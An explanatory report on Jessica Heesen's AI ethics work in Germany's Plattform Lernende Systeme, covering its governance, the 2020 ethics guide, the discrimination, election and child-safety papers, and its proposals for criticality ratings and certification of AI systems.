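# Jessica Heesen's AI ethics work in Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme

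## The platform, its ethics working group and Heesen's role

Jessica Heesen is a German media ethicist at the University of Tübingen. Until the end of 2025 she co-led the law and ethics work of the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform"), a network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence that the German research ministry set up in 2017. The platform uses "learning systems" to mean machines, robots and software that learn from data and then carry out tasks without a person programming each step. Heesen is lead author of several of the platform's papers, which focus on three ideas: self-determination (people's freedom to decide for themselves), criticality (how much harm an AI system could do in a given use) and certification (an independent body's confirmation that a system meets recognised standards).

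The weight such papers deserve depends partly on who funds the body behind them, who chooses its members, and whom its authors represent.

### An independent broker with a minister in the chair

Germany's national academy of engineering, acatech, and the High-Tech Forum, which advised the federal government on research policy, suggested the platform. A flyer from Plattform Lernende Systeme (2018) attributes the suggestion specifically to the forum's expert group on autonomous systems. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research acted on the suggestion in 2017 and still funds the network under its present name, the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. Members work unpaid, and both co-chairs thank them for this in the forewords to the platform's September 2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*. An office at acatech, with staff in Munich and Berlin, coordinates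 the work and publishes the results.

The members sit in seven working groups. Five cover fields of application or the economy (work and training, business models, mobility, health and care, learning robots), and one covers the underlying technology. Heesen's group deals with IT security, privacy, law and ethics.

A steering committee above the working groups sets the direction. The research minister and the president of acatech have chaired it together since 2017, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025). The current chairs are Dorothee Bär, minister since May 2025, and Claudia Eckert, who took over for acatech that July. Eckert is a computer security researcher and has belonged to the security and ethics group from the start. The ministry appoints the committee's members. In September 2025 it had twelve besides the chairs, eight of whom worked for companies, including SAP, Bosch,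 Infineon and the translation firm DeepL. One of the others, Regina Ammicht Quinn, is an ethicist and also comes from Tübingen.

The platform describes itself as an *unabhängiger Makler*, an independent broker that brings together research, business, politics and civil society and sets out options for action. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mission statement* lists this role alongside the aim of making Germany the leading supplier of the technology. The two can conflict, because promoting national industry gives the platform a stake in the outcome, which a broker between industry and the public should not have. The platform is also not independent of government in the ordinary sense, since a minister co-chairs it and her ministry picks the committee. The word "independent" makes most sense if it means independence from any single company, university or association.

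Civil society is represented unevenly on the platform. Trade unions such as IG Metall and ver.di have representatives in the group on work, as do the Catholic charity Caritas and a federation of self-help organisations for disabled and chronically ill people in the health group. The steering committee has no representatives from such organisations.

The platform was still active in late 2026. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) reports that the main item at its steering committee's seventeenth meeting, on 22 June, was the government's new AI roadmap, which aims for AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030. Susanne Boll, who leads the group on business models, spoke about the economic potential of generative AI, and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, from the security side of Heesen's group, spoke about the new attacks that AI agents make possible. On 29 October, idw's *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität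 von Robotern* (2026) announced a further discussion paper, on how large AI models could help robots of different makes work together.

### The working group and its two halves

The group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics has two sub-groups. *WG 3*, the group's page on the Plattform Lernende Systeme website, lists the questions each one addresses. The security and privacy sub-group asks how AI can protect computer systems, how attackers might use it, and how to defend AI systems themselves. It also asks how developers can use personal data while respecting informational self-determination, the right to decide in principle who receives one's data and how they use it. The law and ethics sub-group covers liability and criminal responsibility, human autonomy and basic rights, and discrimination. It has also asked whether the law should create a right of ownership in data, and how society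 can have a say when learning systems are introduced.

Heesen led the law and ethics sub-group with Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy in Cologne. Christoph Bieber, who runs a research programme on digital democracy at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at Dresden University of Technology, took over on 1 January 2026, according to CAIS's *Christoph Bieber Takes Over as Co-leader* (2025). The group's page still listed Heesen and Rostalski as members in mid-2026.

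The platform's own statements conflict on who heads the security half. All of them list Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, as one of the heads. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *IT Security*, an undated page, lists Peter Rost of the security firm secunet as the other. The progress report of September 2025 instead lists Detlef Houdeau of the chip maker Infineon, with Rost among the ordinary members. Houdeau is the safer answer for 2025 because the report is dated.

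The two halves also differ in membership. In 2025, Plattform Lernende Systeme listed 16 people for security and privacy. Eight came from universities or research institutes, and six worked for companies (Infineon, IBM, secunet, Giesecke+Devrient, Brighter AI and Super.AI). The other two came from public authorities: Werner Schindler from the Federal Office for Information Security and Marit Hansen from the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein. Law and ethics had 22 people, 19 of them academics. The other three worked for Deutsche Telekom, SAP and IBM. Andrea Martin of IBM belonged to both halves.

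The ethics papers come from a group made up mostly of professors, which gives the papers legal and philosophical depth and limits how far any one company could steer them. But the law and ethics list included no public authority, and no union, consumer association or other group representing people affected by AI decisions, so academics had to argue on those people's behalf.

### What Heesen brings from media ethics

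Heesen heads the research group on media ethics, philosophy of technology and AI at Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW). She sits on the centre's board, according to bidt's *Prof. Dr. Jessica Heesen*, which also mentions her research on "digital afterlife" technologies and how they may change mourning. The speaker biography *Jessica Heesen*, from the Berlin digital society conference re:publica, lists her subjects as free expression on social media, the role of algorithms in public communication, children's privacy online and the development of AI in line with values. It also lists the handbook on media and information ethics among her publications.

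Heesen's interview in the 2025 progress report is the clearest statement of what this background contributes. In it she says she regards AI applications for communication as media. Like other media, they show only part of reality and can spread falsehoods, but they can also help a public to inform itself and reach an understanding. For AI to serve democracy in this way, she argues, the infrastructure of public communication would have to be in the hands of its users and favour content that matters for the common good, rather than, as it does now, whatever brings in the most advertising money. Heesen compares the present situation to a road network owned by large American companies. Everyone may drive on it, but the owners decide the routes, the traffic lights and the speed.

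Looking at AI this way reveals harms that a lawyer might miss. Discrimination law, for example, starts from a person who has been treated worse than others. A flood of cheap AI-generated videos may wrong nobody in particular, yet Heesen counts it as an indirect harm to democracy because it devalues public communication and takes up attention with irrelevant material. Her position on decisions by public bodies is closer to a lawyer's. She holds that AI may support human decisions but must not replace them, and adds that in practice people often leave the whole decision to the system, for lack of time or skill or out of misplaced trust.

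None of her published biographies gives a start date for her work with the platform. She was lead author of a paper from the group in April 2020, and an undated biography, ZKM's *Jessica Heesen*, describes her as head of the whole working group. Her narrower post, leading only law and ethics, must have come later. It may date from September 2022, when new leadership teams took office across the platform, according to MCML's *New Workinggroup Management Teams Start Work* (2022), but that notice names only the Munich centre's own researcher.

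Heesen takes part as an individual expert. The platform lists people by name, followed by their employers, and these people write the papers. IZEW has not adopted the papers, and they do not represent its views. The same is true, at least formally, of SAP and IBM, whose employees are also members, although an employee of a company that sells AI is in a more delicate position than a professor on the question of which AI products need outside checks.

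### How a paper comes about, and whose view it states

According to CAIS, the law and ethics sub-group meets about four times a year to discuss current topics and develop papers, interviews and videos. The steering committee supplies ideas, and the office edits and publishes. How a paper comes about varies. In March 2020 the platform held a round table on certification at which other organisations presented their projects. They included the standards body DIN and a testing programme under the Federal Office for Information Security and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. A short discussion paper followed in April, setting out the problem and leaving the proposals to later papers. In May 2024 Heesen, Bieber and the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger sat on a public panel about AI and elections at re:publica, and the group's white paper on the subject appeared in July. The office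 then turned material from the white papers into a website with a quiz on spotting deepfakes.

The first page of *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, an April 2020 paper by Heesen and colleagues, gives the platform's rule for the short discussion paper, or *Impulspapier*. Such a paper briefly analyses a current question and gives the opinion of its individual authors, not of the working groups or the platform as a whole. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* doesn't quite follow this rule, since its introduction says what "the members" of the platform would like to do about certification.

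White papers are longer, and their standing is less clear. The progress report contains no equivalent rule for them. It lists each white paper under a working group, but it lists discussion papers the same way, so the listing does not clarify their standing. According to the report, members develop "positions" in their working groups, which suggests that a white paper is more than a private opinion. One can safely say only that a white paper is the worked-out result of a group's discussions and that its named authors are responsible for it. Nothing indicates that all 200 members vote on the text, and the ministry's role in the steering committee does not make a white paper government policy.

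Two other formats are easier to attribute. The steering committee's members write position papers themselves, such as the one on sustainability described in acatech's *Sustainable with AI*. These papers come closest to a statement by the platform's leadership. The explainers in the *KI Kompakt* series name only the platform, not a working group.

### Ethics by, in and for design

In November 2018, a year after the platform began, the federal government adopted its first national AI strategy. It called for "ethics by, in and for design", meaning that ethical questions should be considered throughout an AI system's development and use rather than left to a review at the end. The working group set out to put this into practice.

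The wording matches a distinction the computer scientist Virginia Dignum published the same year. In her terms, ethics *by* design means building a capacity for ethical reasoning into the system. Ethics *in* design covers the methods engineers and regulators use to analyse a system's ethical effects. Ethics *for* design concerns the people and organisations involved, and includes codes of conduct, standards and certification.

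On this reading of the strategy, the working group took up only part of it. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics*, a web page from Heesen's time as co-leader, states that learning systems cannot make their own moral decisions or judge their decisions by a moral compass, so ethical standards must apply to how people program and use them. This leaves little room for ethics *by* design in Dignum's sense and places nearly all the emphasis on the other parts of the formula. The strategy also pointed in this direction, since Heesen and colleagues cite it as one of several policy documents that demand AI certification.

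The group's main papers appeared in this order:

- 2019: a white paper on AI and discrimination, by Susanne Beck and colleagues.
- April 2020: the discussion paper on certification.
- October 2020: the white paper *Ethik-Briefing*, a guide to developing and using AI responsibly.
- Late 2020: a white paper on certification, with the proposals that the April paper had put off.
- 2021: a white paper on criticality.
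- July 2024: *KI im Superwahljahr 2024*, a white paper on generative AI and democratic processes.
- September 2024: *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*, a white paper on AI in the justice system.
- By December 2025: a white paper on AI and the modernisation of public administration.

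## Self-determination, justice and privacy as requirements for AI

The working group tried to put "ethics by, in and for design" into practice with its ethics guide, *Ethik-Briefing*, published in October 2020. Jessica Heesen wrote it with Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in Karlsruhe, Tobias Matzner of Paderborn University and Alexander Roßnagel of the University of Kassel. *Ethik-Briefing* addresses four groups. Developers are the companies that build AI systems, and providers put those systems into their products. Users are the companies, public bodies or citizens who apply them. Affected persons are the people affected by the results, including a company's customers and its own staff. The same person can change groups. For example, a job-centre clerk who works with AI represents a user, but she becomes an affected person when her bank uses AI to rate her credit.

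### Three assumptions and three values

The guide starts from three assumptions. AI must not harm people, communities or the environment, or any harm must at least be small and outweighed by a greater benefit. Everyone involved must obey the law. Systems must be technically robust, meaning reliable enough that they never pose an unacceptable safety risk.

On this base stand three values, each with principles that spell it out and preconditions for realising it.

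| Value | Principles | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Promoting autonomy; taking responsibility | Explainability; comprehensible results; variety of supply; open interfaces and interoperability |
| Justice | Equality; non-discrimination; diversity; fair access to the benefits of AI; sustainability | Duties to give information during development and use; clear responsibility and accountability |
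| Privacy | Withdrawal from the public; anonymity in public; informational self-determination; integrity of personal identity | Transparency about data; minimal data collection; privacy by design |

Privacy requires transparency because it includes informational self-determination, which people can exercise meaningfully only if they know how the other party will collect, analyse and use their data.

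Much of this comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. Heesen and colleagues cite the guidelines for the demand that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and for complaint channels, procedures for safely stopping a system and precautions against excessive trust in it.

The guide does not claim that all three values can be realised equally. Serving one may mean restricting another, as in its example of an epidemic, when limits on individual freedom may be urgently needed so that everyone has equal access to health care. Heesen repeated the point in acatech's press release on the guide, *Develop and apply AI responsibly* (2020), saying that "not all values can always be realised at the same time". This is realistic, but the guide neither ranks the values nor provides a procedure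 for weighing them. Two conscientious companies could strike opposite balances and both claim to have followed it. The assumptions about law and robustness set the firmest limits, since even the assumption about harm allows some weighing.

### What self-determination requires

Heesen and colleagues define self-determination as everyone's freedom to develop their personality, as far as this does not violate the rights of others. AI can increase this freedom by helping people make decisions and relieving them of work, but it can also reduce it by making decisions about them, especially when they do not know that this is happening or on what terms.

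Even if a company publishes its source code, its data and the function its system optimises, a rejected applicant may still have no idea why she was rejected. The authors therefore ask for *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, the ability to follow how a result came about. Someone has to translate the technical finding into terms that relate to the affected person's life. The detail needed depends on the person's role, so whoever supervises the system needs transparency at the technical level, but an affected person does not.

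The guide treats market structure as a matter of self-determination because an explanation of an AI system is of little use to people who have no alternative to it. Powerful AI is expensive to build, so according to the guide, successful systems are likely to strengthen companies that are already large, particularly on digital platforms where one company takes most of the market. Open interfaces let other companies connect their services to a system, and interoperability lets customers replace one part without giving up the rest. The guide therefore proposes competition policy measures, such as making open interfaces compulsory and making it practical for people to take their data elsewhere.

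The best-known requirement is that developers should design AI systems so that a human always makes the final decision. In industrial settings where a system neither interacts with people nor affects them, it is enough that someone can be held responsible. There is also an exception for automated decisions that are guaranteed to be exclusively to the user's advantage.

That exception covers fewer cases than it seems to. A benefits office could let software approve clear claims automatically, provided that a human decides every case the software would refuse. Hiring doesn't fit the exception, because favoring one applicant disadvantages another. The wording is also loose. The guide defines "user" to include the employer who runs the software, so the exception, read literally, would cover a decision that benefits only the employer. It makes sense only if "user" here means the person the system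 is deciding about.

Human sign-off also guarantees little. In the guide's medical example, a group of specialists considers the AI's recommendation, and the doctors then decide together with the patient, who knows that AI took part. Staff in an office with hundreds of files have less time. In *Responsibility in Technology Development*, a Plattform Lernende Systeme interview on the guide, Heesen says that staff must understand such a system at least in outline and be able to oppose its decision. In later remarks on time pressure and misplaced trust, she acknowledges that they often do not.

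### The hiring example

The guide's main example of injustice is software that a large company uses to pre-sort job applications. The developers trained it on data about people the company had successfully hired over the previous ten years. Most of them were men, so the software treated being male as an advantage and systematically ranked women lower, without the recruiters' knowledge.

Heesen and colleagues assign tasks to everyone involved:

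- Developers should filter discriminatory variables out of the training data and document how they did it, or else use data that represent the relevant groups adequately. They should disclose where the raw data come from, check their quality, watch for new discriminatory features that machine learning produces, put together diverse teams and make fairness a goal alongside efficiency.
- Providers should check whether the product will reach people who need special protection, or will operate where one side has far more power. They should train the staff who work with it and set up their own checks for injustice.
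- Users, here the hiring company, should avoid AI where the risk of discrimination is high. Where they do use it, a human should check its recommendations for plausibility, at least in samples. Users and providers should both give applicants a way to report problems.
- Affected persons, here the applicants, should where possible withhold data that could lead to discrimination, and avoid discriminatory systems.
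- Lawmakers should require transparency about the data behind critical systems and give affected persons a way to object. They can also set criteria for non-discrimination, fund research on fair AI, reorganise the federal anti-discrimination office for the task and set standards that make certification possible.

The sampling rule is hard to reconcile with the demand that a human make the final decision. If the software sorts 500 applications and a recruiter checks 20 of those it rejected, the software has in effect made the final decision on the other rejections.

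Removing the sensitive variable also does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other data can reveal the same information. In an invented example, half of all applicants are women, but nine in ten past hires were men. Career breaks appear on 5% of men's CVs and 40% of women's, and have never influenced a hiring decision. As a result, 22.5% of applicants have a break, compared with 8.5% of past hires. Software that favours applicants who resemble past hires will mark down career breaks, and with them many women, even though it has no data on anyone's sex.

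The advice to watch for new discriminatory features concerns this problem but includes no method for finding them. The proposed alternative, representative data, would help if the only fault were that the data contained too few women, but if earlier managers had judged equally good women more harshly, the software would still learn that judgement. *Ethics by Design*, a survey of the field by Mönig, Grimm and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that technical solutions alone often cannot repair biased data and that measures of fairness do not always achieve what their makers intend.

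A better test is to compare how the software ranks men and women who are otherwise similar. For that, the developer has to know each applicant's gender. The sensitive variable should therefore stay out of the ranking but remain available for checking. This brings justice into conflict with privacy, which favours collecting less data. Applicants who follow the advice to withhold such data make discrimination harder to detect. The guide allows trade-offs between values, which is useful here, but it does not apply this approach to the case.

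### Duties that fall on the person affected

Under "taking responsibility", Heesen and colleagues hold that nobody may evade their own duties by pointing to another person's free choice. Their example is a company that hides its privacy obligations in incomprehensible terms and conditions and then relies on the customer's consent. Yet they also expect a good deal of the people affected. Besides withholding data, these people should give it only to reputable providers who make it properly anonymous or pseudonymous, read the information provided, ask for more where it is missing, and put pressure on companies through complaints.

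The paper acknowledges part of the difficulty, which is that doing without a technology has disadvantages. It concludes that there must be a variety of products so that people can choose freely. Complaint channels and legal rights are also meant to support them.

This answer is reasonable for a consumer choosing a voice assistant, but it fails in the hiring example, where the employer chooses the software and the applicant can only decide whether to apply. More competition among software makers gives only the employer more choice. Complaint channels help the applicant only if she suspects something, and a rejection letter gives her little reason to. She also cannot judge whether a provider really makes data anonymous, which is work for an auditor. She therefore has to rely on the law, especially the proposals for transparency about data and a right to object.

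The guide does address mainly developers, providers and users, and it presents all its measures as options. Its list for affected persons is harmless as advice to the public, but it would break the guide's own rule if a company could cite an applicant's failure to follow it.

### Company practice and the lack of enforcement

To find out whether companies can apply these values, the platform interviewed people from three of its member companies: two from SAP, one from Deutsche Telekom, and Stephanie Fischer, the founder of datanizing, a start-up that makes text-analysis software. They did not share the common fear that ethics is a competitive disadvantage, and Fischer said it could become a selling point.

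They described concrete practices. Telekom adopted AI guidelines in spring 2018 and made them a step in its security and privacy assessment for new products. SAP had an internal ethics handbook, an internal steering group and an outside advisory panel. Datanizing describes its product to customers as a Swiss army knife for text analysis, to avoid oversimplifying the system or expecting laypeople to understand all of it. The guide's own standard of comprehensibility requires an explanation of particular results, but the comparison only explains what the tool is for.

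This evidence is thin. The companies belong to the network that published the guide, their representatives described their own employers' efforts, and nobody assessed whether the measures had reduced discrimination or improved anyone's understanding. The interviews also left out the people affected by AI and organisations that only use it. They show that some companies had procedures in 2020. The guide describes the measures as first steps and adds that whether state regulation is needed remains a question in each case.

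Critics of ethics guidelines doubt that voluntary steps achieve anything. Mönig and colleagues report the concern that companies or other interested parties may promote ethics by design as "soft law" to ward off stricter, enforceable rules, and note that voluntary compliance has its limits. Their survey also includes Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's 2016 objection that building values into a design assumes someone will build the system, when it may be right to abandon it. In the foreword, Dirk Lanzerath and Aurélie Halsband ask whose ethics a system contains, and warn that people may passively follow the path a product sets and stop making their own moral judgements.

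The last worry applies only weakly to Heesen's group, which rejects the idea of moral machines and wants people to keep making the decisions. Crawford and Calo's objection is stronger. The guide tells users to avoid AI where discrimination is likely, but it has no equivalent instruction for developers, who could decline to build such a system.

Heesen and colleagues concede that some uses of AI need uniform standards set by policymakers. Heesen herself has called codes of ethics a weak form of regulation, compared with strong forms such as legally required certification. This answers the criticism that the guide is a substitute for law. But a company reading the guide in 2020 could not learn from it which uses needed binding rules. The guide offered only a rule of thumb that ethical principles should carry more weight in development as the risks increase.

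### Elections as a harder case

Job applicants know that somebody is making a decision about them, but voters may never notice the AI that influences them, and the harm may fall on public debate as a whole. The group first took up the subject in 2021. *KI-Systeme und die individuelle Wahlentscheidung*, by Heesen, Bieber and colleagues, found that German campaigns hardly used AI yet, and the platform headed its press release *More opportunities than threats*. By 2024, with generative AI in wide use, the tone was more worried.

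In *KI im Superwahljahr 2024*, Bieber, Heesen and colleagues (2024) distinguish deliberate deception from error. Before the New Hampshire primary, callers used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to buy votes appeared two days before the 2023 election, when the country's rules on statements just before a vote made it hard to spread a correction. The errors came from chatbots, one of which attributed the leading candidates in the state of Hesse to the wrong parties. In April 2024, ChatGPT told a user posing as a German voter who would be 16 on the day of the European election that the minimum voting age was 18, when it was 16.

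Both kinds of falsehood damage self-determination, because people who choose on false information are not making the choice they think they are. Fakes can also discredit the truth. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's May 2024 interview *Demokratische Wahlen im KI-Zeitalter*, Heesen described the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that AI can fake any recording. She also saw benefits in AI, such as tools that help voters compare party programmes according to their own priorities.

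According to the white paper, there was too little data in spring 2024 to say whether AI changed election results. Bieber and colleagues thought AI was more likely to damage trust indirectly than to affect votes directly, and suspected that how fast social media spread falsehoods mattered more than the use of AI to make them. They also warned against digital paternalism that underestimates voters' ability to cope.

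The paper acknowledges limits to its recommendations. Digital signatures can prove where genuine material comes from, but people who spread fakes will not use them. Watermarks help to identify AI-generated content only if nobody can remove or forge them. Attackers adapt to detection software. The paper therefore also recommends blocking accounts that spread political falsehoods on a large scale, or limiting their reach, with legal safeguards against censorship. It calls for schools and adult education to teach people about AI, but insists that society must not shift responsibility for fair elections onto citizens. The paper is firmer on this point than the ethics guide. Heesen's interview sounds more like an appeal to the individual, because she asks people to check content before sharing it, although she also names independent media and stable institutions as conditions.

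Later evidence supports the caution about effects. TAB (2024), the German parliament's technology assessment office, reported that observers saw only a few cases of AI-generated content that year, did not consider them decisive and noticed no marked effect of deepfakes on German elections. Grunwald, a co-author of the white paper, headed that office when the ethics guide appeared, so the two assessments may not be fully independent. In *KI und Wahlen*, Muñoz and Laumann nevertheless call 2024 a turning point because AI played a significant part in German campaigning for the first time. The two findings are compatible, since parties can use AI heavily without changing many votes.

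Attempts at manipulation continued before the federal election of February 2025. XplaiNLP's *Interview with DW* describes a Deutsche Welle fact-check of AI-generated "influencers" that looked like attractive women and spread right-wing disinformation. It does not establish whether the attempt succeeded. *Gesamtgesellschaftliche Resilienz gegen Desinformation in Zeiten technologischen Wandels stärken*, by Freihse, Rother and colleagues, reports that 84% of people in Germany consider disinformation a large or very large problem for society, but lists its actual effect on attitudes as an unanswered research question.

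Bieber and colleagues had already argued that democracies should resist manipulation even if nobody can show that it changed an outcome. This argument justifies labels and better education, which place little burden on voters. It is a weaker basis for restricting accounts, because nobody can judge whether a limit on speech is proportionate without some estimate of the harm.

### Children

The guide and the election papers mostly assume adults who can judge for themselves once they have good information. *KI und Kinder*, a white paper by Heesen, Heine and Hüngsberg from May 2026, deals with children, who are still acquiring that ability. Children often cannot understand what agreeing to the use of their data means, and their parents, who usually have to consent for them, often cannot assess the technology either. Many of the risks come from products working as intended. For example, a chatbot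 companion that is always available and always agrees gives a child little practice in handling disagreement.

Protection has a drawback here too, since strict age checks would require more personal data from everyone. The authors want to combine protection with teaching children to use AI critically, and they want systems for children to leave room for contradiction and delay. They say that generative AI in 2026 still made errors that children regularly failed to recognise. The guide supports self-determination mainly through more information and a wider choice of products. These do little for a seven-year-old, so the duties fall on the companies that make the products and on the adults who regulate them.

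## Criticality and certification: which AI systems to test, and who tests them

Three papers address which uses of AI need binding rules, a question the ethics guide did not answer for companies. In the discussion paper of April 2020, Heesen and colleagues explained why AI is hard to certify and ended with nine open questions. That November, Heesen and 19 co-authors offered answers in a white paper on certification. Six of the twenty worked for companies, including Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, and one worked for the German Trade Union Confederation, so business and labour had more say than in the ethics guide. In 2021, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel examined criticality, the idea those answers depend on, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*.

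### From voluntary promises to bans

A conformity assessment checks whether a product or process meets requirements set beforehand. The maker, the buyer or an independent third party can carry it out, but only a third-party assessment is certification. Certification is based on recognised standards, and the certificate usually expires after a set time. Certification is mostly voluntary, but a law can require it.

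Heesen and colleagues distinguish certification from four other measures:

- **Self-commitment:** a company or trade association declares that it will follow certain rules. The declaration is not legally binding.
- **Quality seal:** a label that anyone may design and award. Usually several makers in an industry agree on the criteria.
- **Official approval:** a legally required test against legislation, carried out by a body that a federal authority has commissioned. New car models go through it.
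- **Ban:** the state forbids a system altogether or in particular uses.

A buyer who sees a seal therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone independent has tested the product.

### Criticality belongs to a use

An AI system is more critical the more harm its use could cause and the less room people have to act, for example by switching it off or choosing another product.

The idea came from Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft, who in 2019 proposed sorting algorithmic decision systems into five classes, ranging from no requirements to a ban. The class depended on how much damage a system could do to individuals and society, and on whether anyone could correct a wrong decision. The Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, based its criticality levels on this model in the same year. Heesen and colleagues widened the second criterion to include whether the person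 could have avoided or changed the system.

Possible harm depends on severity and likelihood. Severity covers deaths and property damage as well as discrimination, lost privacy and threats to democracy. Likelihood is harder to judge. Werner Damm, a safety researcher in Oldenburg whom Heesen and her colleagues interviewed for the 2021 paper, explains that engineers can trace which failures would lead to an accident, but have no reliable method for calculating how often a learning system will misclassify something. Heesen and her colleagues therefore look instead at how many people use the system and how often, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and how well the user can control it. The number of users is a weak substitute, since two equally popular products can have very different error rates.

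Connections to other systems affect control. A false reading that passes from one system to the next becomes the basis for further decisions, and the error gets harder to contain. But a connection can also lower criticality if the other system has safeguards that catch such errors.

People have more room to act if they can opt out or change the settings, know enough to do so, and can find an alternative on the market. It also matters whether they can reverse the result, as a customer can by returning a mistaken online order but nobody can after a death on the road. acatech's *AI regulation* (2021) adds the example of share-trading software, which leaves its owner more control if it only recommends sales than if it carries them out.

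A system's criticality depends on how it is used. Heesen's example, which acatech quotes, is software for detecting hate speech. It may seem fairly harmless at first, but a totalitarian state could use it to find and eliminate criticism. The certification white paper makes a similar point with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot works without supervision while its owner is out, and this high degree of autonomy can be quite unproblematic. Its criticality rises if it also collects data about the household and sends them to the manufacturer.

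No formula combines the two dimensions. If a system can kill, that counts heavily even when people have many ways to intervene. The authors want somebody to weigh each case, which is sensible, but two assessors will probably reach different results.

### Why a rating is not enough

The subtitle of the 2021 paper calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness. Systems need a rating before release because people who are harmed often lack the knowledge and money to pursue a claim afterwards. But some harm only becomes visible in use, especially when a system keeps learning, so Heesen and colleagues also want monitoring, quick and simple complaint procedures, and liability rules settled in advance. In their view, companies dealing with each other could mostly divide responsibility by contract, but the manufacturer should remain responsible when a highly critical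 system affects consumers. Public bodies should be fully responsible for the systems they use.

The same paper includes an interview with the Erlangen ethicist Peter Dabrock. He argues that if a system's criticality depends on both its learning and its surroundings, regulators can either supervise so closely that they hold back innovation or rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the event. In the second case, he doubts that criticality contributes much to trustworthiness. He accepts it as a first check of technical robustness, but warns that certifying systems on this basis could create a false sense of security.

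Dabrock's warning is a persuasive argument against treating a rating as proof of safety, but a weaker one against using ratings to decide which systems to examine, because inspectors cannot test every system and need some way to choose.

### The seven rows

Heesen and colleagues connect criticality to regulation in a seven-row table, ordered from low to high. The examples come from their accompanying text.

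| Row | Who checks | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, the maker or an outside body | Anything from no check to a certificate, all voluntary | Spam filters, plagiarism detection |
| 2 | The maker | The state requires a self-declaration, a self-commitment or a check between supplier and customer | None |
| 3 | An accredited outside body | The state requires companies to agree on criteria and have the outside body check them | None |
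| 4 | An accredited outside body | The state requires certification against recognised standards | Software that allocates university places |
| 5 | A public authority | The state requires certification by the authority itself | Credit scoring by firms with great market power |
| 6 | A body acting for the state | Official approval against legislation | Self-driving cars |
| 7 | The state | Restriction or ban | Possibly remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance |

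Rows 2 and 3 mark the point where voluntary measures end, and a company unsure of its duties would most need examples there.

Some of the examples are also open to dispute. It is unclear why credit scoring belongs a row above a central allocation procedure for school leavers. Market power is a good reason to rank credit scoring high, because a borrower has nowhere else to go if every bank buys its scores from the same firm. But a school leaver cannot avoid the allocation procedure either, and a wrong result can keep her out of a career. Plagiarism detection is harmless when a student checks her own draft, but if a university relies on it to revoke degrees, it would move up the table under the paper's own principle that criticality depends on how a system is used.

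Where the state wants to make a check compulsory, it assesses criticality itself or decides who does. Elsewhere, companies and developers assess it. This means the party with the most to gain from a low rating assesses new, unregulated uses.

### What the examiners would look at

Product certification examines what a system does and how it works, including its algorithm, data and effects on people. Process certification examines how a company developed the system, introduced it and maintains it. Heesen and colleagues recommend either product certification or a mixture of the two. They advise against certifying manufacturers themselves, and doubt that certificates for individual developers would justify the cost.

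They also say that the manufacturer may carry out process certification itself in some circumstances. By their own definition, this would not be certification, because it involves no independent party.

The criteria mostly spell out the ethics guide's values of self-determination, justice and privacy. *Certification of AI systems*, the English summary by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, divides the criteria into six that every certified system must meet and four that a company can add for a "certification plus".

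| Minimum criteria | Additional criteria |
|---|---|
| Transparency, traceability, verifiability and accountability | Open interfaces and the ability to work with other systems |
| Functional safety and reliability | Human-centredness and user-friendliness |
| Avoidance of unintended effects on other systems, people and the environment | Sustainability |
| Equality and non-discrimination | Marking and limiting what the system can do |
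| Protection of privacy and personality | |
| Self-determination, including openness about the use of AI and the human role in decisions | |

The minimum criteria are less demanding than the ethics guide published a month earlier. The guide called for a human to make the final decision in nearly every case that affects people, but under the criteria a system that decides entirely alone could apparently pass if people know that it does so. Sustainability has become optional, as have open interfaces, which the guide treated as a precondition of self-determination. The criteria may be less demanding because a larger and more commercial group wrote them, or simply because a certificate needs criteria that an examiner can test.

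### Testing a system that keeps changing

A certificate describes a product as it was when tested, but some AI systems keep learning afterwards. In acatech's *Certification of AI*, Müller-Quade says that companies sometimes stop developing conventional software because recertifying it costs too much. The problem is worse for learning systems, which change even without an update.

The white paper proposes a sequence of tests. An optional check could begin when the developers write the specification, and the main product test comes before delivery. Systems that keep learning then undergo periodic tests, particularly in critical uses, much as cars undergo roadworthiness inspections. The time between tests can increase if no irregularities are found, or if the maker can prove that further learning will not make the system less safe. A recall always leads to a new test.

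For the repeat test, examiners could use a "freeze" procedure, in which they preserve the old version and compare the current one with it to see whether and how the system has changed. The comparison does not show whether the change was an improvement. It can also miss a problem that Heesen and colleagues described in the April paper. A system that no longer learns can still get worse because its surroundings change or a worn sensor delivers poor data. The frozen and current versions would then be identical and make the same mistakes, so examiners would have to test both on fresh data from the place where the system is used.

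If a carmaker updates its lane-keeping assistant, Heesen and colleagues want examiners to retest that component and not the whole car. They add that individually safe components can interact in unexpected ways, so somebody still has to check how the new part works with the rest. Modular testing therefore saves money only if the maker has designed the parts to be fairly independent.

The paper also says that a good certificate should remain valid when the system and the technology change. This is hard to reconcile with periodic retesting if the certificate covers a particular version. The requirement makes sense for a process certificate, which covers the maker's methods and does not depend on what the system later learns. But careful methods do not guarantee a good product, so a process certificate cannot replace the product test where the stakes are high.

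### Training data as an example

The white paper applies the scheme to training data, whose criticality depends on how the system will later be used. If criticality is low, the maker may choose to have an accredited body certify the data. If it is high enough, a state-authorised body or a public authority must certify them. Certification should happen during development, and at the latest before the product goes on sale.

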